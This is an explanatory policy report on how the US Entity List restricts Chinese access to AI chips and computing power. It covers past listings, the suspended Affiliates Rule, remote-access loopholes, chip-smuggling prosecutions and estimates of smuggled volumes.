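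For a buyer outside China with no Chinese parent, a listing can replace license-free access to advanced chips with a presumption of denial. This is still true in Germany, and it was true in Singapore until November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies that have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, if their suppliers report to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

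Listings will probably make less difference than before in countries where advanced chips now require a license, but they still matter. The country requirement only obliges the seller to apply for a license, while a listing usually adds a presumption that BIS will deny it. Listings also cover weaker chips and ordinary American hardware that the country requirement does not.

### What a listing alone does not stop

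A listing does not automatically apply to the company's subsidiaries or sister companies. When BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, it acknowledged that the list had until then "completely excluded" any company it did not name, however close its ties to a listed one. That approach applies again while the rule is suspended. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can usually buy American server processors without a license if it is buying them for itself.

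If the subsidiary passes the processors to its parent, the parent is the end user and the seller needed a license from the start, but this can be hard to discover. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that listed companies could set up new firms to deceive exporters in this way. It can send sellers an is-informed letter about a suspected front company, or tell them orally and follow up in writing within two working days, but only if it knows the company exists. The gap matters less for advanced AI chips, since the chip controls already cover any company with a Chinese ultimate parent.

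Export controls built around the movement of goods are harder to apply to rented computing. A company can pay a data center in Malaysia to run its software on H100s there and get the results without receiving a chip. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under that advice, a listed company could rent computing time on chips it could not buy.

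BIS restricts some of these arrangements. In its November 2026 rule, it noted that an existing requirement already applies if a company with Chinese headquarters buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives H200s in China to screen its remote users and keep out prohibited parties, including those on the Entity List. A listed company should therefore not be able to rent H200s that its unlisted neighbor bought under that rule, if the neighbor screens properly.

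The November 2026 rule also requires licenses for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A BIS listing alone does not trigger this requirement, so a listed company in Turkey or India could apparently still rent advanced chips abroad if it has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

Listed companies can also buy from Chinese manufacturers. An ordinary listing does not affect a sale between two companies in China if the product is not subject to the EAR. Footnote 4 could in principle apply to a sale within China, because it covers foreign-made items wherever they are and includes transfers within a country. If a Shanghai factory used American machines to make a chip for Shanghai Fudan, it would seem to need a BIS license to deliver it. But BIS would have great difficulty detecting the sale, and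 further US penalties would have little effect on a factory that is already on the list and does no business in the United States.

The Chinese government has been trying to build up this alternative supply since before the chip controls began. In 2014 it set a goal of having a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and it has supported the effort with state financing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. BIS can use footnote 5 to make equipment harder for Chinese factories to get, but if a factory makes a processor entirely with Chinese technology and tools, BIS has no jurisdiction over its sale to a listed company in China.

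## Who has been listed over AI chips and computing power?

BIS has listed organizations over computing power since 2015. It has tried to keep computing power from users such as supercomputing centers and AI companies, to hold back Chinese companies that make their own AI chips, and to cut off suppliers and go-betweens that obtain goods for others. Some listings had more than one aim. BIS listed the chip designer Sophgo partly for developing AI chips and partly because it might divert goods to Huawei.

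### Users of computing power

In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers at these centers, and BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) linked the machines to "nuclear explosive activities". The four needed a license for every item subject to the EAR, but BIS reviewed applications case by case, which was mild by later standards.

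BIS explained in the same rule that it does not announce listings in advance because a party could use the time to set up aliases and new addresses. NUDT still managed to buy goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (June 2019). "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "defense technology", so the alias was essentially a partial translation of the university's name. BIS added the alias and the addresses to the entry, which now carried a presumption of denial.

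That rule also listed five new parties. Two of them, the server maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, were leading China's work on exascale computers along with NUDT. These machines can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The Wuxi institute belonged to the Chinese military, and Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. The other three were Higon, a chip company, and two businesses in which Higon held stakes. BIS listed these three because Sugon owned most of Higon, in effect applying an ownership test case by case six years before the Affiliates Rule.

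Four months later BIS listed AI companies for a different reason. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The companies included the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. BIS accused all 28 parties of involvement in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not mention military use or the companies' computing power.

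In April 2021, BIS (2021) again targeted supercomputing, adding the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip developers (Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and a Shanghai design center). The Department of Commerce called supercomputing vital to developing perhaps almost all modern weapons in *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

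In October 2022 the comprehensive chip rule applied the new footnote 4 to 28 Chinese parties already on the Entity List. Sixteen came from the supercomputing listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021. The rest included iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu, Dahua and a SenseTime company, but not Hikvision. BIS reasoned that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made abroad, where ordinary controls would not effectively limit the American contribution.

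In January 2025 BIS listed ten companies in the corporate group of Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models. Its one-sentence reason in the Federal Register (2025) was that the companies advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS named no weapon, military customer or American product. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis, according to The Edge Malaysia. License applications for the ten companies are subject to a presumption of denial, but their entries do not carry footnote 4.

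In the 2015 listing, BIS cited specific American parts in specific machines. By 2025, it was prepared to list a company because of its field of research and how BIS believed the military used that research.

BIS added 80 more names on March 25, 2025, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 82 across separate rules that took effect on March 25 and 28. Twelve of the additions concerned AI, supercomputers and AI chips, and BIS put these in a separate rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025).

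Two of the 12 were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. According to BIS, they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes. Both received footnote 4, unlike Zhipu, perhaps because BIS cited their work on chips. The footnote does the most harm to organizations that order their own chips from foreign factories.

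Six more were subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. BIS had listed Inspur Group in 2023 but left out its subsidiaries, and the newsletter Sinocism reported that the whole group would now come under the foreign direct product rule. Unlike a supercomputing center, Inspur builds machines for other users, so its listing also affects its customers.

The remaining four, including the server maker Nettrix, had supported China's exascale program. The Commerce Department said they had also provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). BIS set the stricter policy of denial for four of the 12, apparently these same four.

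### Makers of rival chips

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, citing a US indictment that accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran. The listing was not over AI, though Huawei is now at the center of China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips. BIS listed Sugon a month later, as Kharon's *U.S. Bars Exports to Chinese Supercomputer Developers* noted at the time. In December 2020 BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, over its links to the Chinese military. It presumed denial only for license applications covering items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, and reviewed other applications case by case.

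BIS first listed AI chip designers in large numbers on December 16, 2022. Of the 36 parties it added that day, BIS described 21 as major AI chip research, manufacturing and sales entities with close ties to the Chinese military and defense industry, or as part of the government bodies that support them. Ten had the name of Cambricon, an AI chip designer, in their own names. Others belonged to the state electronics group CETC, and one was the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS accused the 21 of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods for military modernization. It applied a presumption of denial to all 36 parties, but footnote 4 only to these 21.

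The other 15 included Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon, and the memory chip maker YMTC, one of China's most important chip manufacturers. BIS said it listed YMTC because the company might divert goods to Huawei and Hikvision.

In October 2023, BIS listed 13 more companies, the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their affiliates. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) states only that they were involved in developing advanced computing chips, which can provide AI for weapons and surveillance. Unlike the 2022 rule, it does not claim that the companies had military ties or had acquired American goods for the military. All 13 received a footnote 4 designation and a presumption of denial.

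Sophgo attracted attention because a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor matched one that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to The Edge Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS listed 16 Sophgo-related companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). BIS wrote that the companies contributed to the development of advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese public security agencies and posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. It gave all 16 a footnote 4 designation.

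Some names in the Sophgo rule's introduction also differ from those in its list entries. The introduction includes "Chengdu Suanfeng Technology", but the list entry is for "Chengdu Suanze Technology". Two other companies appear as "Sophgo" in the introduction and as "Suanneng" in their entries. An exporter that copied the names from the introduction into its screening software could miss a listed customer.

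BIS has fairly consistently given footnote 4 designations to companies that design AI chips, including Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC in September 2025. According to Kharon, BIS listed them and Fudan's related companies for seeking American goods for military modernization, taking part in China's advanced chip sector, and directly supplying the country's military, government and security services.

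### Suppliers and go-betweens

In April 2024 BIS listed four Chinese companies, Linkzol, Xi'an Like, Beijing Anwise and Sitonholy, among 11 additions. In the official notice, BIS said only that they had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of military modernization, a phrase it has used for many unrelated companies. On the same day, Kevin Kurland, a Commerce Department enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that the four were involved in providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs and military intelligence users, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists 4 Chinese firms for helping military get AI chips*. Because the notice did not mention AI chips, other listings described in the same words may also have concerned them, and any count of AI-related listings is probably too low.

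BIS has listed many other suppliers for helping companies already on the list. In December 2022 it added the chip manufacturer PXW because of a risk that it would divert goods to a listed party. Late in 2024 it added companies it viewed as part of a "shadow network" around Huawei, and two of the March 2025 additions had sold products to listed parties including Huawei and its chip design arm, HiSilicon. In September 2025 BIS accused GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology of buying equipment for SMIC's subsidiaries, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

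On October 8, 2025, BIS made its last additions before a long pause, in another rule called *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Of its 29 entries, 19 are in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. The rule has a weaker connection to AI, since its best-known targets, the Arrow companies, were listed over components found in drones. But three of the entries are addresses, and BIS can use address listings against chip smugglers too. If a dozen trading companies share an office in Hong Kong, BIS can list the office's address and also cover any company that registers there later.

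### With a comprehensive rule, or alone

The table covers the main rules that named supercomputing centers, AI companies and AI chip designers.

| Date | Main targets | Number added | Stated reason | Footnote 4 | Comprehensive chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and three supercomputing centers | 4 in China, of 11 | Supercomputers linked to nuclear explosive activities | Added in October 2022 | None |
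| June 2019 | Sugon, Higon | 5 | Exascale computing with military uses, and ownership ties | Added in October 2022 | None |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Xinjiang police | 28 | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | Added for five companies in October 2022 | None |
| April 2021 | Four supercomputing centers, Phytium, Sunway | 7 | Support for the military and weapons programs | Added in October 2022 | None |
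| December 2022 | Cambricon, CETC units, YMTC | 36, including 21 AI chip entities | For the 21, seeking American goods for military modernization | Yes, for the 21 | Ten weeks earlier |
| October 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads | 13 | Developing advanced chips | Yes | Issued together |
| January 2025 | Sophgo | 16 | Developing advanced chips, and risk of diversion to Huawei | Yes | Issued together |
| January 2025 | Zhipu | 11, including one lithography company | AI research, or lithography, for military use | No | Same day, but on another subject |
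| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Inspur units, Nettrix | 12, of about 80 | AI, chips and supercomputers for military-linked users | Yes | None |
| September 2025 | Shanghai Fudan, Sino IC | 32, many unrelated to AI | For the chip companies, military supply and a role in the advanced chip sector | Yes, for two | None |

Before October 2022, BIS had no comprehensive rule on AI chips to accompany its listings. For the next two years or so, it listed chip designers when it was also writing or updating such a rule. The law firm Thompson Hine wrote in *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022) that most of the December 2022 additions were directly related to the effort to restrict the technologies covered by the October rule.

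BIS issued the October 2023 listings together with two comprehensive rules, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and relied on those rules for part of its argument. To explain why advanced chips were dangerous, it referred readers to "an upcoming amendment" of the regulations. In its finding against Biren and Moore Threads, BIS was therefore mostly applying a general policy to two companies that fitted it.

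The Sophgo case shows most clearly how a listing and a rule serve different purposes. The listing stopped Sophgo from ordering more chips without a license, but another unknown designer could have placed the same order for Huawei. The accompanying rule, described in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), therefore put a broader license requirement on the factories. A factory can avoid this requirement if, for example, BIS has approved or trusts the designer and the designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.

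The March and September 2025 listings were not accompanied by a chip rule, and they went further than earlier listings in targeting server makers and research institutes.

### How often BIS adds names

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added to the list every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher, which works out to about 73 rounds. Only a handful were the AI-related rounds described here. Many others dealt with the diversion of goods to Russia and Iran, or updated entries for companies that had changed their names.

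Additions had already slowed before they stopped. The September 2025 round was the first since March, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* (2025). That gap of 168 days was almost five times the earlier average. BIS added names in both September and October, but after October 8 it added none until November 2026, when it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed. At the earlier pace, it would have made about 11 rounds in those 13 months.

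Koren and Spicher attribute the halt to the trade truce with China and argue that a list that stops growing loses value because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. A trading company can be replaced in a few weeks, and its replacement can buy until BIS finds it. The halt matters less for China's supercomputing centers and leading chip designers, which are much harder to replace and whose entries remained in force throughout the pause.

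## How do chips get past a listing, and would an ownership test stop them?

A listing works only if the seller can tell that a listed company is behind an order. Companies have gotten around the list by changing their names, buying through unlisted subsidiaries or new companies, using resellers in other countries, and having an unlisted firm place the order.

Much of the evidence comes from AI chip smuggling, which only partly overlaps with evasion of the Entity List. An H100 needs a license for China no matter who buys it, so someone who smuggles one to an unlisted start-up in Shenzhen breaks the chip rules without violating the Entity List. The American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 are mostly based on the chip rules. They are still useful here because a smuggler supplying a listed company could use the same kinds of front companies, and the court papers sometimes show who owned them.

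### Names, branches and subsidiaries

Tenco repeatedly changed its name, choosing new names that Koren and Spicher describe as seemingly unrelated to the old one. A listing still applies after a name change, and a seller who ships to the renamed company is still liable. But most sellers check customers by comparing their names with the list, and Tenco's new names would have produced no match until BIS added them to its entry.

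Foreign branches are another way around a listing. BIS has traditionally applied a listing to a company's branches only in the country under which the company is listed. In the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not apply to that office unless BIS had listed it too or there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide. The Affiliates Rule extended every entry to all foreign countries, but while the rule is suspended, the Malaysian office is outside the listing again.

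A company's listing does not cover subsidiaries that are separate legal entities, even in the same country. BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries two years after it listed Inspur Group. In the meantime, sellers could supply those subsidiaries with many ordinary American server parts for their own use, although it was well known in the trade that Inspur Group owned them.

Sometimes the seller itself arranges the detour, as when Applied Materials shipped its machines through South Korea. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* identifies the customer as SMIC and reports 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. BIS had warned the company by is-informed letter in September 2020, three months before it listed SMIC. Applied Materials apparently reasoned that assembly and testing in South Korea amounted to a "substantial transformation", which made the machines foreign products outside the EAR.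 BIS answered that the phrase appears nowhere in the EAR. The dispute was about jurisdiction, so better information about SMIC's ownership would not have changed it.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

The Sophgo case shows how a listed company can benefit from another company's order. TSMC needed a license to make chips for Huawei, but Sophgo was not on the list when it ordered the chip that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

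TSMC said in October 2024 that it had alerted the US government to a possible violation. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites both reports and says TSMC was still under investigation that June.

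TSMC could have checked Sophgo's name against the list and found nothing. An ownership check would have helped only if listed companies held at least half of Sophgo, and BIS mentioned no such stake when it listed Sophgo in January 2025. The chip's design was probably the better warning, since TSMC could see that it was making a powerful AI chip for a fairly small customer. The rule for chip factories that BIS issued with the listing accordingly starts from what the factory is making.

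### The American prosecutions

The largest case became public in March 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, which worked with a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes for China.

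The indictment does not name the server maker, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

The front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says at least $510 million worth were diverted to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. It gives no firm figure for the rest, though news reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse so that the server maker's auditors would think the real machines were still there, and reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

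The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 9, 2026. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled his trial for November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The manager remained a fugitive. Taiwan has indicted nine more people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips.

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Unsealed court documents say that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to KEDT (2025), the local US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets and said that more than $50 million to fund the scheme came from companies and people with ties to China.

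The $160 million figure includes attempted exports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts 1,776 Hao Global chips that investigators believe reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's figures imply in two other cases, those chips would be worth some $44 million, so most of the $160 million in chips probably never reached China.

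A smaller case in Florida involved Janford Realtor, a company that had never taken part in a real estate transaction. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four people who allegedly used the company to buy Nvidia chips and send them through Malaysia and Thailand. They got 400 A100s to China before law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

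In California, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a company founded shortly after the October 2022 chip rule. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports that ALX sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, while companies in China and Hong Kong paid it directly. One shipment, worth $28.4 million, was supposedly for a customer in Singapore whom American officials could not find.

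The most recent arrest was also in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company over servers for "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term US government documents now use for "artificial intelligence". According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the company was Earthmade Computer, and the servers allegedly went to Malaysia and Singapore first. One order, for 27 servers containing H100s, cost about $7.6 million.

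Some attempts fail because a supplier asks questions. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes one such case. In October 2023 a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. The buyer paid more than $20 million up front. When he asked the seller to add two colleagues to an email thread about compliance, the seller replied that one of them worked for a company based in China and that it was "odd" to include nobody from the Thai company. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company.

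| Case | Front or first destination | Quantity | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Forwarders in Southeast Asia | More than 20 shipments; Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Florida company, then Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, December 2025 | Texas shell company | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
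| Server maker case, March 2026 | Company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Thai orders, March 2026 | Two Thai companies | 750 servers, then 500; neither sale completed | Three people charged |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Owner charged |

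The dates are when the cases became public. Except where someone has pleaded guilty, these are allegations. Prison sentences can be short. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced one conspirator to a year and a day.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, because successful smugglers leave little public record. Researchers start from known cases and dealers' claims, then estimate how much those sources miss.

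CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model simulates smuggling by shell companies, which buy fairly small quantities from resellers in other countries, and by real cloud companies acting as fronts, which buy large quantities directly from server makers or chip companies and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS ran the model many times with different guesses for the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

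CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and two may list the same chips.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts a more powerful chip as several H100s and a weaker one as a fraction. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of it.

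Epoch AI reached that figure by combining two estimates of the same quantity. One follows chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The allegations in indictments and news investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. If half of the alleged quantity reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be

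282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

The half is only an illustration, but the result is close to Epoch AI's own median of 530,000 for this method. With the same half, a detection rate of 80 percent gives about 176,000 and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.4 million. Epoch AI chose its median detection rate of about 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

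The other estimate starts from dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, roughly 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

Epoch AI also compares its figures with the CNAS estimate and with an extension of that estimate to 2025 by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

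| Period | Source | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

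The three sources agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's tally of allegations, the server maker case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

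None of these figures shows how many chips went to companies on the Entity List. They also leave out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Smuggling into China has almost certainly been large, probably more than 100,000 chips a year, but the share that reached listed buyers could be small or very large.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule extends a listing to foreign companies in which listed parties hold, directly or indirectly, a stake of 50 percent or more. BIS took the standard from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which has long used it for financial sanctions.

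The stakes of different listed owners add up, even if the owners are unrelated. The National Law Review gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by one Entity List company and 20 percent by another. Neither stake alone would bring the company under the rule, but together they reach exactly 50 percent, which is enough.

The rule also applies along chains of ownership. A company it covers counts as a restricted owner itself, so any foreign company in which it holds 50 percent is covered too, and so on. The percentages are not multiplied together at each step.

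If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. BIS gives the example of a company owned 35 percent by a listed entity that faces a presumption of denial for all items, and 15 percent by another whose milder entry covers only items on the Commerce Control List. The company gets the stricter owner's terms, and BIS says the result would be the same if the stakes were reversed. Foreign direct product rules work the same way, so if one of the owners has a footnote 4 designation, a factory in Taiwan must treat the jointly owned company as a footnote 4 company.

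A seller's duties depend partly on what it knows. If it knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but not how much, it must determine the share, get a license or find an applicable license exception before shipping. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29. A seller that knows of no listed owner may ship, but it is still liable if listed parties turn out to own half or more of the customer.

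BIS's ownership rule does not cover American companies, whoever owns them. It also does not cover the subsidiaries of a company restricted only because it operates at a listed address, since many unrelated firms may share a corporate services office.

### Two ownership charts

Suppose BIS has listed two Chinese companies, Alder and Birch. Alder's entry requires a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, and Birch's entry is less restrictive. Both companies own shares in Cedar, an unlisted trading company in Hong Kong, and private investors hold the rest. Cedar owns shares in Dogwood, which runs a data center in Malaysia.

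| | Alder and Birch own 50% of Cedar | Alder and Birch own 49% of Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's stake in Cedar | 30% | 29% |
| Birch's stake in Cedar | 20% | 20% |
| Does the rule cover Cedar? | **Yes**, on Alder's terms | **No** |
| Cedar's stake in Dogwood | 50% | 100% |
| Listed companies' share of Dogwood, multiplied through | 25% | 49% |
| Does the rule cover Dogwood? | **Yes**, on Alder's terms | **No** |

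If two listed companies, Alder and Birch, together own half of Cedar, and Cedar owns half of Dogwood, their combined economic share of Dogwood is a quarter. An American supplier then needs a license to sell Dogwood even an ordinary server processor, and BIS will presume denial. If they instead own 49 percent of Cedar, and Cedar owns all of Dogwood, their share of Dogwood is 49 percent, but the supplier can usually sell it the same processor without a license.

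The rule is based on ownership, not control, so the result in the 49 percent case would be the same even if Alder could appoint most of Cedar's directors. BIS tells sellers to treat large minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs, and it can list Cedar by name if it has evidence against the company.

BIS could have chosen a lower threshold and asked for comments on doing so. A 25 percent threshold would cover Cedar in both charts. It would also cover many companies in which a listed party is just an investor, and sellers could no longer rely on the systems they use for OFAC's rule.

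The charts matter less for advanced AI chips than for the processor, because the chip rules already require a license for both Hong Kong and Malaysia. The Affiliates Rule would still affect the odds of approval. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can apparently qualify for the case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, but if the rule returns, the subsidiary will usually face the same presumption of denial as its parent.

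### Hidden owners

A new shell company is harder to deal with than Cedar, because its registered owners may be private individuals with no public connection to a listed company. If they secretly hold the shares for the listed company, the rule may well apply, but the seller has no easy way to know. BIS refers to "opaque ownership structures" and limited access to accurate ownership data in some countries. Red Flag 29 doesn't help if the listed owner is completely hidden, since it applies only when the seller knows that a listed party owns some share of the buyer.

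A front may also have no listed owner. A listed company can pay an independent trader to order goods for it, and a percentage ownership test would not catch that arrangement.

Most of the fronts in the American chip cases seem to be of this kind. Two of the people charged owned Janford Realtor, Hsu owned Hao Global, and the man arrested in October 2026 owned Earthmade Computer. All three companies were American, so the Affiliates Rule would not have covered them, whoever owned them. In the server maker case, the Justice Department alleges that executives of the Southeast Asian company worked with the defendants, but does not mention a listed owner. The public record therefore gives little reason to think an ownership test would have stopped these schemes.

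The failed Thai orders suggest that checking the customer's business works better than checking its shareholders. The chip manufacturer stopped a $170 million sale by trying to confirm that the end user was real. Such checks can also fail, as the dummy servers show. CNAS recommends two measures that don't rely on the buyer telling the truth about its owners. BIS would require notice whenever controlled chips are exported or change hands, and chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

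Finding shell companies also takes investigators. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

### China's response and the suspension

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and lasted six weeks. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate, without giving its source, that the rule newly restricted 20,000 companies in China. That would be almost six times the number of names on the entire list. Even if the estimate is far too high, the rule was probably the largest single expansion of the list's reach.

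In October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. On October 30 the United States announced a one-year pause of the Affiliates Rule, and China committed to suspending its new controls for the same period, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by the law firm Skadden. They point out that BIS suspended the rule for every country. A listed Turkish trader's subsidiaries got the same relief as a Chinese chipmaker's, although Turkey had no part in the deal.

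The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule through a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that removed the new provisions from November 10, 2025, and would have restored them automatically a year later. On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would run until January 10, 2027. BIS extended the suspension to the same date in a rule published on November 9, the day the first suspension ended.

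Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry made a matching move that day, suspending its controls on those entities for another two months. China had put them on its export control list in April 2025, so both governments now have name-based restrictions that they can suspend or restore in negotiations. The National Law Review expects the Affiliates Rule to remain a bargaining tool, so it is hard to predict whether the rule will return in January.

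### Is the screening worth the cost?

Exporters' lawyers complain mainly about the duty to investigate. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* calls the obligations "eye-popping". The US government publishes a combined screening list that sellers can search by name. Until September 2025 it included every company that the Entity List covered, but under the Affiliates Rule it does not. Sellers therefore have to research their customers' shareholders or pay a data company to do so, and they remain liable if the data are wrong. The National Law Review advises them to map customers' ownership, keep records of their reasoning and rewrite contracts before January.

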